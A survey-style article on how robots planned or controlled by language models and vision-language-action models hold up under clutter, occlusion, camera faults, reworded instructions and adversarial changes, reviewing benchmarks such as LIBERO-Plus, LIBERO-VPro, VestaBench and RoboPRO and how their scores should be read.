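# Robustness of language-model-planned robots to clutter, occlusion and adversarial perturbation

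## How a language model plans for a robot

Some robots get their plans from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and, in most current versions, images. When a person says "bring me the mug", the model turns the request into steps: go to the table, find the mug, pick it up, and carry it back. Other software then moves the wheels and the arm. A model used this way is called a language-model planner, and the ready-made behaviours it can use, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer, are called skills.

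Conditions in homes and workshops make a robot's task harder. Objects unrelated to the task get in the way (clutter), a mug sits half hidden behind a kettle (occlusion), people word their requests loosely, and someone may deliberately alter a scene or a sentence to make the robot fail. Researchers study robustness to find out how much of its ability the robot keeps under such conditions.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early version of the design, which ran on a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. For each skill, the language model supplied the probability that the skill's description, such as "pick up the apple", was the right next step for the request. A separately trained function estimated the probability that the skill would work from the robot's current situation, which is low for picking up an apple when no apple is in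 view. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, added it to the text and scored the list again, until "done" scored highest. Over 101 requests in a mock kitchen, human raters accepted 84% of the plans and 74% of the executions. In the real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%.

### The pipeline and where errors enter

The gap between a good plan and a finished errand is still there. Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, gave ten household tasks to a Toyota service robot. All ten plans were valid, and the robot finished six of the tasks. Their planner writes one function call at a time from a fixed list of functions and places. For the mug, the calls would run like this:

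```
Navigation(dining_table)
DetectObject(mug)
Grasp(mug)
Navigation(instruction_point)
Pass(mug)
```

The instruction point is the spot where the person is waiting.

Perception has to turn camera pixels into objects with positions, and it can miss the mug or mistake something else for it. In one of the Toyota trials, the vision model found no outline for a bottle under the room's ordinary lighting. The detection call returned nothing, and the robot stopped before trying to grasp anything.

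The results of perception then become a scene description, either a list of objects in words or the picture itself. An object missing from the description will probably be missing from the plan. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) also describes memory errors in robots that work across several rooms, in which the software stored an object with the wrong location or retrieved the wrong entry. Some experiments skip this stage. Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback*, assumed that the robot knew every object's location in advance, so their success rates do not measure perception.

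The plan can name the wrong object, omit a step or put the steps in the wrong order. When Sim and colleagues packed all their instructions into a single long prompt, the model responded to a request for a cola by calling the handover function straight after the grasp. The robot would have released the can at the table while the person was elsewhere. In *DROM* (2026), a system in which a language model strings together learned movements, the model produced a wrong sequence of skills in 42 of 250 runs. These errors were the largest single cause of failure and occurred mostly on requests like "clean up", which allow several valid strategies.

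Skills can fail physically, such as when the gripper slips or the base parks where the arm cannot reach its target. Problems can also arise when the robot switches from one skill to the next. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes runs in which one skill left the arm in a pose that the next skill had never learned to start from.

Feedback is meant to catch these errors, but it can also be wrong. If a success check wrongly reports a failure, the robot retries needlessly. A false report of success is worse, because the planner continues as if the robot were holding a mug it had failed to pick up. *MobiAgent* traces many of these false successes to occlusion or bad timing.

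When a step fails in the system that Bhat and colleagues built, the language model receives the error message with an explanation and replans. The new plan starts from the failed step because a real robot cannot reset its surroundings to their starting state. After a fixed number of attempts, the program skips the step. A planner can waste these attempts by repeating stale actions, which *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of several robots working together, lists among its typical planning errors.

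The main cause of failure differs between systems. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 81 failed episodes in simulated kitchens to the earliest error that the robot never repaired. It attributed 21.0% of the failures to planning, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the base, and 53.1% to the arm's handling of objects. An error did not count if the robot completed the affected step within its next three replanning attempts, so the percentages cover only errors that feedback failed to fix, and the total number of mistakes was presumably higher. Planning caused the most failures in *DROM*, and the two papers together suggest that no stage is the weakest in general. The weakest stage depends on the task, with vague requests leading to more planning errors and fiddly objects to more failures in the robot's skills.

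### Three designs

Much recent evidence comes from robots whose language model does more than choose skills. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what produces the action, a distinction that is useful for interpreting any result.

| Design | What the model decides | What other software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | Which skill to run next, and on which object | The grasp, the path and the motor commands |
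| Direct control by a general model | The steps, and where the gripper or base should go | The joint angles that get it there |
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | The movement itself, many times a second | Little beyond the motor controllers |

In direct control, a general multimodal model with no task-specific training commands the movements of the robot's arm and base. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave such models three camera images and four possible commands: move the arm, drive the base, wait, or stop. The models had no tools to locate or grasp objects for them. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had models send seven numbers for each physical arm: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far to open the gripper. Conventional code then computed the joint angles and blocked sudden large movements.

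Without a detector, the model has to work out where the mug is from the image. Wu and colleagues found this to be the main difficulty. When they raised the image resolution from 224 × 126 to 640 × 360 pixels, the success rate of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, rose from 65.0% to 83.3% on 20 simulated tasks with three runs each.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is trained on robot data to map camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands. The one that Liu and colleagues tested sent commands 20 times a second, whereas the general models chose one movement at a time, each lasting up to ten seconds. A VLA usually produces no readable plan. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports misaligned grasps, early releases, gradual drift and choices of the wrong object. Because the same network produces all of these errors, it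 is hard to tell whether the model misunderstood the task or controlled the movement poorly.

Systems that combine a language model with a VLA are common. In Wang and colleagues' kitchen experiments, a language-model planner used a VLA as its skill. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of adding a VLA to direct control by GPT-6 Astra. When Astra could hand steps over to the VLA, success fell from 90.0% to 58.3%, because Astra delegated most actions even where the VLA was unreliable. When the VLA proposed each action and Astra corrected it, success rose to 96.7%. The same two models gave both the worst and the best results in that comparison, so knowing only that a robot uses a VLA is of very little help in predicting how well it will perform.

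### What a conventional planner needs and guarantees

A conventional planner chooses steps by searching an explicit model of the world. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of this model as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the state resulting from each action, a starting state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal.

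The usual way to write this down is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. An action for picking up the mug might read:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?object ?place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?place)
                     (at ?object ?place)
                     (hand-empty))
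  :effect (and (holding ?object)
               (not (at ?object ?place))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

An action's preconditions must hold before the robot performs it, and its effects hold afterwards. A planner using this file could never plan for the robot to hand over a mug it had not picked up.

Most planners that work from files written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) are sound and complete (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *LLM+P*). This means that any plan they return is logically correct, and that they will find a plan if one exists, given enough time. But the plan is only correct for the situation the files describe, so an error in a file can still send a robot to an empty shelf. When the *LLM+P* researchers asked GPT-4 to translate a puzzle about stacked blocks into PDDL, it invented a term and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. It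 got the file right when the prompt included a worked example.

PDDL alone also leaves out geometry. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, it can establish that picking comes before placing, but not how the robot does either. Task and motion planning (TAMP) searches jointly for the sequence of actions and for the grasps, positions and paths that make it possible. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pot that belongs on a burner where a kettle already stands. The robot cannot place the pot while the kettle is there, so the planner has to change the sequence and move the kettle first. A bottle in front of the mug likewise has to be moved first.

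PDDLStream (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) adds small generating programs to the PDDL files. Separate programs propose resting places for an object, grasps, arm positions that fit a given grasp, and paths, and another tests each path for collisions. The planner searches over the results so far and runs the programs again if it can't find a plan. The guarantee is weaker than for PDDL alone because there are infinitely many grasps and paths. The algorithms find a plan if one exists, but the general problem is undecidable, so the search may never end on an impossible task.

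The larger limitation is that the basic TAMP problem in the 2020 survey assumes that the state of the world is completely known, that every action has a certain outcome, and that every object is a rigid body, or a set of jointed rigid bodies, of known shape. A mug hidden behind a kettle violates the first assumption before the robot has moved. The survey treats uncertainty as an extension of the basic problem.

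### Robustness, and three senses of "adversarial"

Robustness here means how much of its performance a robot keeps under a stated change. If a robot fetches the mug in 80% of trials normally and in 60% with the lamp dimmed, its success rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, to three quarters of its normal value. The change has to be named because success in dim light doesn't show that the robot will succeed with a shifted camera. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tests six changes separately: the robot's state, the camera's position, image quality, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings and the lighting. A perturbation is a controlled change that leaves the correct outcome the same, so asking for a different mug counts as a new task.

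*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added two kinds of feedback to SayCan, a success detector and object names supplied by a person. On tasks that required the robot to both drive and handle objects, SayCan's success rate without this feedback fell from 50% to 0% when people interfered with the robot. With both kinds of feedback, it stayed at 75%. The study spread 120 runs over eighteen combinations of method, task and condition, so each figure comes from only a handful of trials.

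The researchers called that interference "adversarial disturbances". In the same paper, they wrote that a false success signal adds "adversarial partial observability", although no adversary is involved. "Adversarial" has three meanings in this literature, and they support very different conclusions.

An adversarial attack is a change that somebody chooses in order to make the robot fail or do something else. Random changes are not attacks, such as the noise that the Inner Monologue researchers added in simulation to the camera image and to the point where the arm set things down. Nor are conditions that are merely hard, such as a crowded sink. The staged interference in the kitchen was not an attack either, because people forced skills to fail so that every method faced the same difficulty, and no one searched for whatever would hurt a particular robot most. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues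 (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, grade attackers by knowledge: white-box attackers know everything, including the model's internal weights, grey-box attackers know some of the components, and black-box attackers have only what any user can say or type. They also note that harmless rewording, such as "grab the red ball off the table" instead of "pick up the red ball from the table", can change what a robot does. A failure after a reworded request therefore does not prove that there was an attack.

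A test with random changes measures average success over many conditions, a test in a hard condition measures success in that condition alone, and an attack searches for the condition where success is lowest. Suppose a robot handles 95 of 100 rewordings of a request and always fails on the other five. Its average success rate is 95%, but an attacker who finds one of the five can reduce the rate to zero by using that wording every time.

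### Why small errors add up, and when they do not

Suppose that fetching the mug takes ten steps, that each succeeds 95% of the time, and that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and failures are independent, it completes a ten-step errand about 60% of the time and a twenty-step errand about 36% of the time. To complete ten steps with 95% reliability, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

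Drops this large can occur in real systems. The VLA that Wang and colleagues used succeeded on 80% of single tasks, but the full system completed only 19% of errands made up of 2 to 15 such tasks. An errand with seven independent parts, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed 21% of the time. The compounding of failures across parts could therefore explain most of the drop, though the errands also required planning and parking, which the single tasks did not.

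Feedback breaks the independence assumption, because what happens at one step now changes what the robot does next. If the robot notices every failure and can retry once with a fresh 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the errand about 97.5%. If it notices only half of its failures, the errand succeeds about 77% of the time. If the retry always fails for the same reason as the first attempt, it does not help, and the errand's success rate returns to 60%. Sim and colleagues warn that this can happen with their planner, which cannot inspect a failed detection and so may repeat the call under the same bad light.

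Retrying also cannot fix some errors. The general models that Leet and colleagues put in direct control of real arms could usually recover from a failed action. Their runs typically ended when the task succeeded, the model reached the limit of 40 actions, or something irreversible happened, such as the arm knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid out of reach.

Failures can also share a cause. If each of ten steps fails in 5% of runs, the errand can succeed in anywhere from 50% of runs, when no two steps fail in the same run, to 95%, when all ten fail in the same runs. If every detection fails at once because a kitchen is dark, the overall success rate moves towards 95%, but the robot fails every time in that kitchen.

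## What robustness benchmarks change and what they score

A robustness benchmark changes tasks that a robot can already do and measures how often the robot still succeeds. The score depends on the original tasks, the kind and size of the changes, the number of trials and the definition of success. Some benchmarks focus on one difficulty. RoboPRO focuses on clutter, RoboQuest and LIBERO-Occ on hidden objects, and REI-Bench and AmbiK on vague instructions. Broader benchmarks mostly test VLAs in simulation, so their results apply to a language-model planner mainly when it uses a VLA to carry out its steps.

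### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Much of this work starts from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, for instance putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers usually test on 40 of its tasks, in four groups of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task comes with about 50 demonstrations for training, and the official test runs 50 trials per task, or 2,000 in all. The best models now score close to 100%. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists scores from 97.1% to 98.6%, including some from models with no earlier robot training.

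In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the same 40 tasks harder by changing seven things, which they divided into 21 components. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. They changed the layout by shifting the target or adding unrelated objects from a stock of 416. They also used a language model to rewrite the instructions, so that a plate might become "the flat surface used for holding food". The table gives success rates for two of the ten models they tested, both VLAs.

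| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

The camera changes affect only the outside camera, so a second camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal. When the outside camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with both cameras succeeded in 59.7% of trials, while the version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%.

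Changes also tend to lower a robot's success rate more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time under either of two changes. Each change preserves two thirds of its successes, so if the effects were independent, the robot would succeed 40% of the time under both. When Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes, it consistently succeeded less often than independence predicts. Scores on single changes are therefore likely to overstate how well a robot would do in a kitchen that is both dim and rearranged.

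Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus by generating 14,000 candidate tasks and removing those that all or most of their trial models solved, which left 10,030. They then assigned each task a severity level based on how many of four VLAs from 2024 and 2025 succeeded at it, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none). The levels depend on how these particular models performed, so the physical change in a level 5 task may be quite small.

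VLA-Arena, another simulated benchmark, sets its levels in advance by distance from the training data. Models train only on level 0 but are also tested on levels 1 and 2, in 11 groups of tasks covering safety, distractors, extrapolation and long-horizon tasks. The VLA in *StellaVLA* (2026) averaged 84%, 62% and 43% on levels 0, 1 and 2, even though it received a demonstration of each target task at test time. On the long-horizon tasks, every method in the paper's comparison scored close to zero on levels 1 and 2.

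Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, against 98.2% on the original tasks. Higher scores can come from a generally more robust model or from training on the same kinds of change that the benchmark tests. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes to the robot's starting pose, which the new training runs did not include. A LIBERO-Plus score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model trained on.

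Papers also differ in how many variants they test. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one VLA attempted all 10,030 variants once each and succeeded at 8,027, or 80.0%, compared with 96.8% on the original tasks. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of 1,506 variants. Both choices are reasonable, but a difference of one or two percentage points between papers means little when the test sets differ.

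### Memorised layouts

A model can score 97% on LIBERO and then fail when its arm starts in a different pose, because the test tasks are almost the same as the training tasks, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. The instruction, objects, background and goal are identical, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A robot that always reaches for the place where the salad dressing stood in training will usually find it there.

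LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the surroundings and the task itself, with 50 trials per task. Changing the task tests performance on new tasks rather than robustness. Moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from above 90% to zero, while the newer π0.5 kept a success rate of 38% on the Goal tasks.

Some individual failures reveal more than the averages. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot grasped at the empty spot, and when they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, it picked up the soup. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made nearly the same movement as it had with the original instruction and fetched the dressing.

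Fei and colleagues saw similar behaviour. A blank instruction hardly changed OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object tasks, but when they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the models usually went for the original one. This undermines the 81.5% for wording in the table above, since a model that ignores its instructions will look robust to any rewording. To distinguish such a model from a robust one, a benchmark needs both changes that should affect the model's behaviour and changes that should not.

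Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, measured how far memory alone can go. Their program learns no control at all. It stores about 137,000 moments from the LIBERO demonstrations, each with its camera images, instruction, arm position and the short stretch of movement that followed. During a test, it finds the stored moments most like the present one and carries out a weighted average of their movements:

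movement = Σ αᵢaᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ/τ)

Here aᵢ is the movement that followed stored moment i, dᵢ is how much that moment differs from the present one, and τ sets how steeply the weights αᵢ fall as dᵢ grows. The weights add up to 1. With 13 matches at a time, this lookup succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO trials, compared with 97.7% for π0.5, the best of the nine VLAs in the comparison.

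A program can solve most of LIBERO, and most of LIBERO-Plus, by looking up an old movement. On a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, the lookup scored 82.4%, ahead of seven of the nine VLAs, and its score fell by 9.3 percentage points, less than any VLA's. This is probably because five of the seven kinds of change (camera, wording, lighting, background and noise) leave the objects and the arm where they were, so the old movement still works if the program recognises the scene. Moving the target, as LIBERO-PRO does, is a much stricter test of whether a robot is using what it sees.

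The lookup's success does not prove that VLAs pass the test in the same way. But Grachev and colleagues also compared the VLAs' movements with the lookup's predictions. Five of the eight VLAs they could compare matched those predictions more closely than held-out demonstrations did, meaning that these models stayed nearer to the average of the training data than real demonstrations do. However, π0.5 beat the lookup on both tests, so it has presumably learned something beyond recall.

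Comparing scores within one paper is much safer than comparing them across papers. In the same study, π0-FAST, a variant of π0, scored 25.7% on the LIBERO-Plus sample, whereas Fei and colleagues had measured 61.6% on the full set. The two teams used different released versions of the model as well as different samples. *vla-eval* (2026), which describes software for running many such benchmarks, lists vague test protocols and undocumented image processing among the obstacles to reproducing published scores.

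### Late, missing and contradictory camera images

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) interferes with the robot's images while the robot is working, so they may arrive late or disagree with each other. In some tests, it also changes the scene. In LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, the images may be blurred or taken from an odd angle, but they arrive on time and agree with each other. LIBERO-VPro has 12 categories of challenge, 96 settings and 3,296 cases, with ten trials per case. Its first evaluation covered three VLAs and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop, over about 196,000 simulated runs.

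The table shows two of the VLAs and one world-action model, LaWAM. "Late" means that images from one camera are delayed, frozen or replayed while those from the other stay current.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.0% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Outside camera late | 37.2% | 21.4% | 10.0% |
| Wrist camera late | 10.9% | 19.7% | 23.3% |
| Outside camera missing | 43.2% | 43.3% | 0.9% |
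| Wrist camera missing | 15.3% | 2.2% | 35.0% |
| Cameras disagree on an object's position | 46.5% | 52.5% | 46.3% |

A late image can do more harm than a missing one. π0.5 succeeded about twice as often with no outside camera as with a late one, perhaps because an old image looks valid but shows the arm or the object where it no longer is. The models also depend on different cameras. LaWAM almost always failed without the outside view, as did π0.5 without the wrist view. All the models had trained on demonstrations with two working cameras, so these results measure performance under faults that were absent from training. Training with faulty images might well improve that performance.

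For the contradictory images, the researchers altered one camera view and left the other unchanged. π0.5 succeeded in 79.2% of trials when the views showed different numbers of objects, but in only 52.5% when they showed objects in different positions. If the views differ only in how many mugs they show, the robot can still reach for the right spot without resolving the conflict.

A high score on some of these tests may be a bad sign. π0.5 succeeded 93.4% of the time when the benchmark masked the target object in its images to varying degrees, but it may have used other clues in the picture or simply moved to the target's usual position. Another test, which adds distractors, helps to show which. π0.5 still succeeded 93.0% of the time with a distractor of the target's colour, but only 22.3% of the time when a distractor took the target's usual position and the target was elsewhere. OpenVLA-OFT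 fell to 4.3% in the same test. The models do use the images, since they fail without them, but they rely heavily on where objects normally are.

They also have trouble when a scene calls for different actions. π0.5's success rate fell to 64.8% when a normally open container was closed, or vice versa. The rate was 97.1% when the container was in its normal state and only looked ambiguous. This suggests that changing the routine, for example by opening the container before putting something in it, is harder than handling an ambiguous appearance.

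### VestaBench and text-level planners

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tests language-model planners without camera images or a robot arm, so a planner cannot fail by misjudging a grasp. Each planner receives a household task and a written description of the scene, and replies with actions such as walking to the toaster or switching it off. A simulator updates a list of facts about the scene after each action.

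The benchmark has 150 tasks, 100 in one simulator and 50 in another. The word "adversarial" in its description covers two things, and neither is an adversarial attack:

- Some scenes start in a misleading state. In one task the planner has to make toast, and the description states that the bread is already in the toaster. A planner in the experiments assumed that it was on the kitchen table.
- Thirty instructions are harmful, such as washing a computer mouse in the sink or unplugging a computer while it is running. The correct response is to refuse by choosing an action called "Avoid".

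Each task has separate goals for success and safety. In the toast task, success requires the bread to end up on the plate, and safety requires the toaster to be off. The main safety rate counts only tasks that the planner completed both successfully and safely. On the 100-task set, GPT-4.1, which replanned once after reflecting on its first attempt, succeeded at 60% of tasks and completed 41% both successfully and safely. On the 50-task set, the figures were 92% and 90%.

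The large difference comes partly from the 30 harmful instructions, which appear only in the 100-task set. The planners in the main experiments refused just one or two of them, and a planner that never refuses cannot score above 70% for safety. On the other 70 tasks, the safety rate was between 51% and 57%. Those tasks mix ordinary and misleading starting states, and the published results pool the two, so there is no way to tell how much the misleading states lowered the safety rate.

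Feedback helped a lot here too. GPT-4.1-Mini succeeded at 10% of the 100 tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once, and at 42% when it chose one action at a time and was given the result of each. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do far better, so the results are more useful for comparing ways of planning than for estimating what a planner can do now.

### What success rate leaves out

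A success rate normally depends on where the objects end up. If the robot drops a mixer on the floor, picks it up and puts it in the cabinet, it gets full marks. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, examined this problem using the top two entries, both VLAs, in a 2025 contest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household chores.

The contest gives partial credit through a Q-score, the share of a task's goals that hold at the end. Rasouli and colleagues added two stricter versions. For a task with N goals and M supporting objects, such as a table or chopping board:

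Q = (1/N) Σ gᵢ

sQ = (1/N) Σ gᵢpᵢhᵢ

seQ = (Σ gᵢpᵢhᵢ + Σ sⱼ) / (N + M)

Every term is 0 or 1. gᵢ is 1 if the robot met goal i, pᵢ is 1 if the object ended up properly upright, and hᵢ is 1 if the robot did not drop or mishandle it. sⱼ is 1 if supporting object j stayed safely within 10 cm of its original position. In a task with three appliances to put away and a cabinet to close, a robot that puts away all three but leaves the cabinet open has a Q-score of 3/4. If it also dropped one of the appliances on the way, its sQ is 2/4.

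Over 20 tasks, the winning entry averaged 0.256 on Q and 0.239 on sQ. This small safety penalty does not mean that the robot was careful. Target objects were often mishandled, and in many cases this had already caused the goal to fail, so there was no credit left to deduct. Robots that fail early also have fewer chances to break things, so a better robot could lose more to the safety terms.

The third score, seQ, is easy to misread because it gives credit for supporting objects that nobody disturbs. This is why the winner's average seQ, 0.356, was higher than its Q-score. In a cabbage-cooking task, the robot met none of the goals and still scored 0.389, while a robot that stood still throughout would have scored 0.556. seQ is more useful when compared with the score the robot would have had if it had disturbed nothing, which averaged 0.395.

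Many researchers count collisions and report a collision-free success rate. Rasouli and colleagues object that some contact is harmless or necessary, as when a robot touches a mattress while picking something up from a bed. They score the consequences of contact, but only for objects that belong to the task, so a vase that the robot knocks over on its way past would not count.

Success rates also give little information about why a robot failed. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the winning entry and found failed grasps in more tasks than any other error. These often involved flat objects, such as books, that the robot needed to slide to the edge of a table before picking up. Stranger errors included putting a chicken on a shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge, apparently because the robot mixed up two tasks from its training. The scores were also unstable. When the researchers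 reran the winner with its published weights and random seeds, the results for three tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27%.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they rank robots by success rate or by how little that rate falls. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark with 20 simulated tasks and 14 kinds of change, and ranks robots by the percentage change in their success rate. A robot that drops from 20% to 18% therefore ranks above one that drops from 90% to 72%, even though the second still succeeds four times as often.

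Its successor, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), shows the same tension with real models. It compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained from scratch, on 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, with 200 trials for each pair of task and change. On the two-armed tasks, visual changes lowered ACT's success about three times as much as π0.5's, but ACT started from 44.5% and π0.5 from only 12.6%. Changes to the instruction, including random words, barely affected ACT, and the researchers suspect it ignores instructions altogether.

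### Does simulated robustness predict robustness on hardware?

Simulated results partly predicted real ones when Pumacay and colleagues recreated four of their tasks with a real arm and 3D-printed copies of the objects. The R² between the two sets of results was 0.614. R² is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The study tested older models that learned by copying demonstrations.

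Morgan and colleagues repeated the comparison with five tasks under seven conditions, running 20 real trials of each combination. The R² between simulated and real success rates was 0.49, and the simulated rates were generally too high. Simulation predicted relative losses better. After they divided each success rate by the rate under normal conditions, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Some of the mismatch must be chance, since a robot that truly succeeds half the time will often score 40% or 60% in 20 trials.

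This is encouraging, but it only weakly supports the VLA results above. The only model in the hardware test was ACT, which is not a VLA. The test varied colours, lighting, object size and the presence of an instruction, but it did not move the camera, and camera changes were among the most damaging in LIBERO-Plus.

*LIBERO-VPro* also tests π0.5 and LaWAM on a physical arm in two tasks, with ten trials per condition. On the pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal trials, in none when the outside camera went black, and in one when a distractor stood in the target's usual position. Both results agree with the simulation. Delaying the outside camera feed cut π0.5's success rate to 20% on pick-and-place but had no effect on a simpler task of moving an object across the table, where it again succeeded in all ten trials.

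On this evidence, simulation predicts fairly well which changes will make a robot perform worse, but it predicts poorly how often the robot will succeed. None of these hardware comparisons included a language-model planner, so it is unknown whether the same holds for robots that use one.

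## How clutter makes robots fail

Clutter makes robots fail in four main ways. A robot can mistake a similar object for its target, fumble the grasp, or hit something in the arm's path. Extra objects also enlarge the planning problem, since the robot may have to move any of them. VLAs fail mostly in the first three ways. As the planning problem grows, conventional planners slow down and language-model planners start to leave out steps.

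### Mistaken objects and failed grasps

Objects that resemble the target tend to do more harm than arbitrary ones. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) put up to 18 distractors on a simulated table and ran 200 trials per condition. With 18 look-alikes, such as forks and spatulas, the VLA π0 put a spoon on a towel in only 43.0% of trials. In another test the distractors were other spoons, and their effect depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Adding four spoons lowered π0's success from 86% to 75% when the request was for the "green spoon", but from 85% to 57% when it was for the "spoon with green handle".

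The researchers then used software to paint the look-alikes out of the camera image, leaving only the spoon, the towel and the arm. Success with 18 look-alikes rose from 43.0% to 77.5%. The forks and spatulas were still on the table, so most of the loss probably came from what the model saw and not from blocked movement. But when the task was to put a carrot on a plate, a moderate number of distractors slightly raised success, and painting them out lowered it. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on scenes full of objects and used those objects as landmarks.

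According to *TAG* (2026), a confused VLA usually makes a plausible grasp that lands slightly off target or on the wrong object. In *Distracted Robot* (2025), Rasouli, Alban and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They generated 6,000 simulated scenes for six simple tasks, with 1 to 12 household objects around the target. They left a gap around the target so the gripper could reach it, and discarded scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden. The table shows the three VLAs that attempted every task.

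| VLA | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Collision-free success, cluttered scenes | Failed grasps, cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 28.7% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 39.5% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 44.4% |

The collision-free figures are very low partly because any contact with a distractor counted as a collision, even a light touch.

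π0 and CogACT had almost the same success rate but failed differently. CogACT usually reached the target and then fumbled the grasp. π0 grasped more reliably, but when it missed, the gripper was sometimes more than half a metre from the target, which suggests that it was going for something else. In one scene, a robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon. At least one of the three models succeeded in about 67% of the scenes, so many of the failures reflect weaknesses of a particular model and not an impossible scene.

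The study also splits success by whether the target was partly hidden. For π0, it gives 34.6% for unoccluded targets and 12.4% for occluded ones. These figures add up to the overall 47.0%, so they must be shares of all trials, not success rates for each kind of target. Without the number of scenes of each kind, they can't show how much harder the occluded targets were. In a more informative breakdown by degree of occlusion, success fell steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden and then levelled off for most models, although SpatialVLA's fell to zero at the highest level.

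Rasouli and colleagues repeated the test with π0 on a real arm, in 216 scenes with 0 to 16 distractors. The robot again succeeded less often as clutter increased, and a single distractor sometimes made it choose the wrong object.

### Obstacles in the robot's path

Distractors in many benchmarks stand off to the side, where they can confuse the robot's vision but not block its arm. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to place obstacles, at least 5 cm apart, in the space that the robot sweeps through in a successful demonstration. About 70% of the obstacles are tall, such as bottles and plant pots. The robot has to steer around the obstacles to succeed cleanly.

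RoboPRO has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in a simulated office, study and two kitchens. Sixty tasks need a single skill, such as taking an apple out of the sink, and 20 chain two to four skills together. Li and colleagues trained three VLAs on 16,000 demonstrations, half of them in scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles. They ran 20 clean and 20 cluttered trials per task. They counted a collision if an object other than the target moved more than 1 cm or turned more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot kept pressing on furniture with a force above 10 newtons.

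| VLA | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collision-free success, clean | Collision-free success, cluttered | Trials with a collision, clean | Trials with a collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 32% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 56% | 33% | 15% | 45% |
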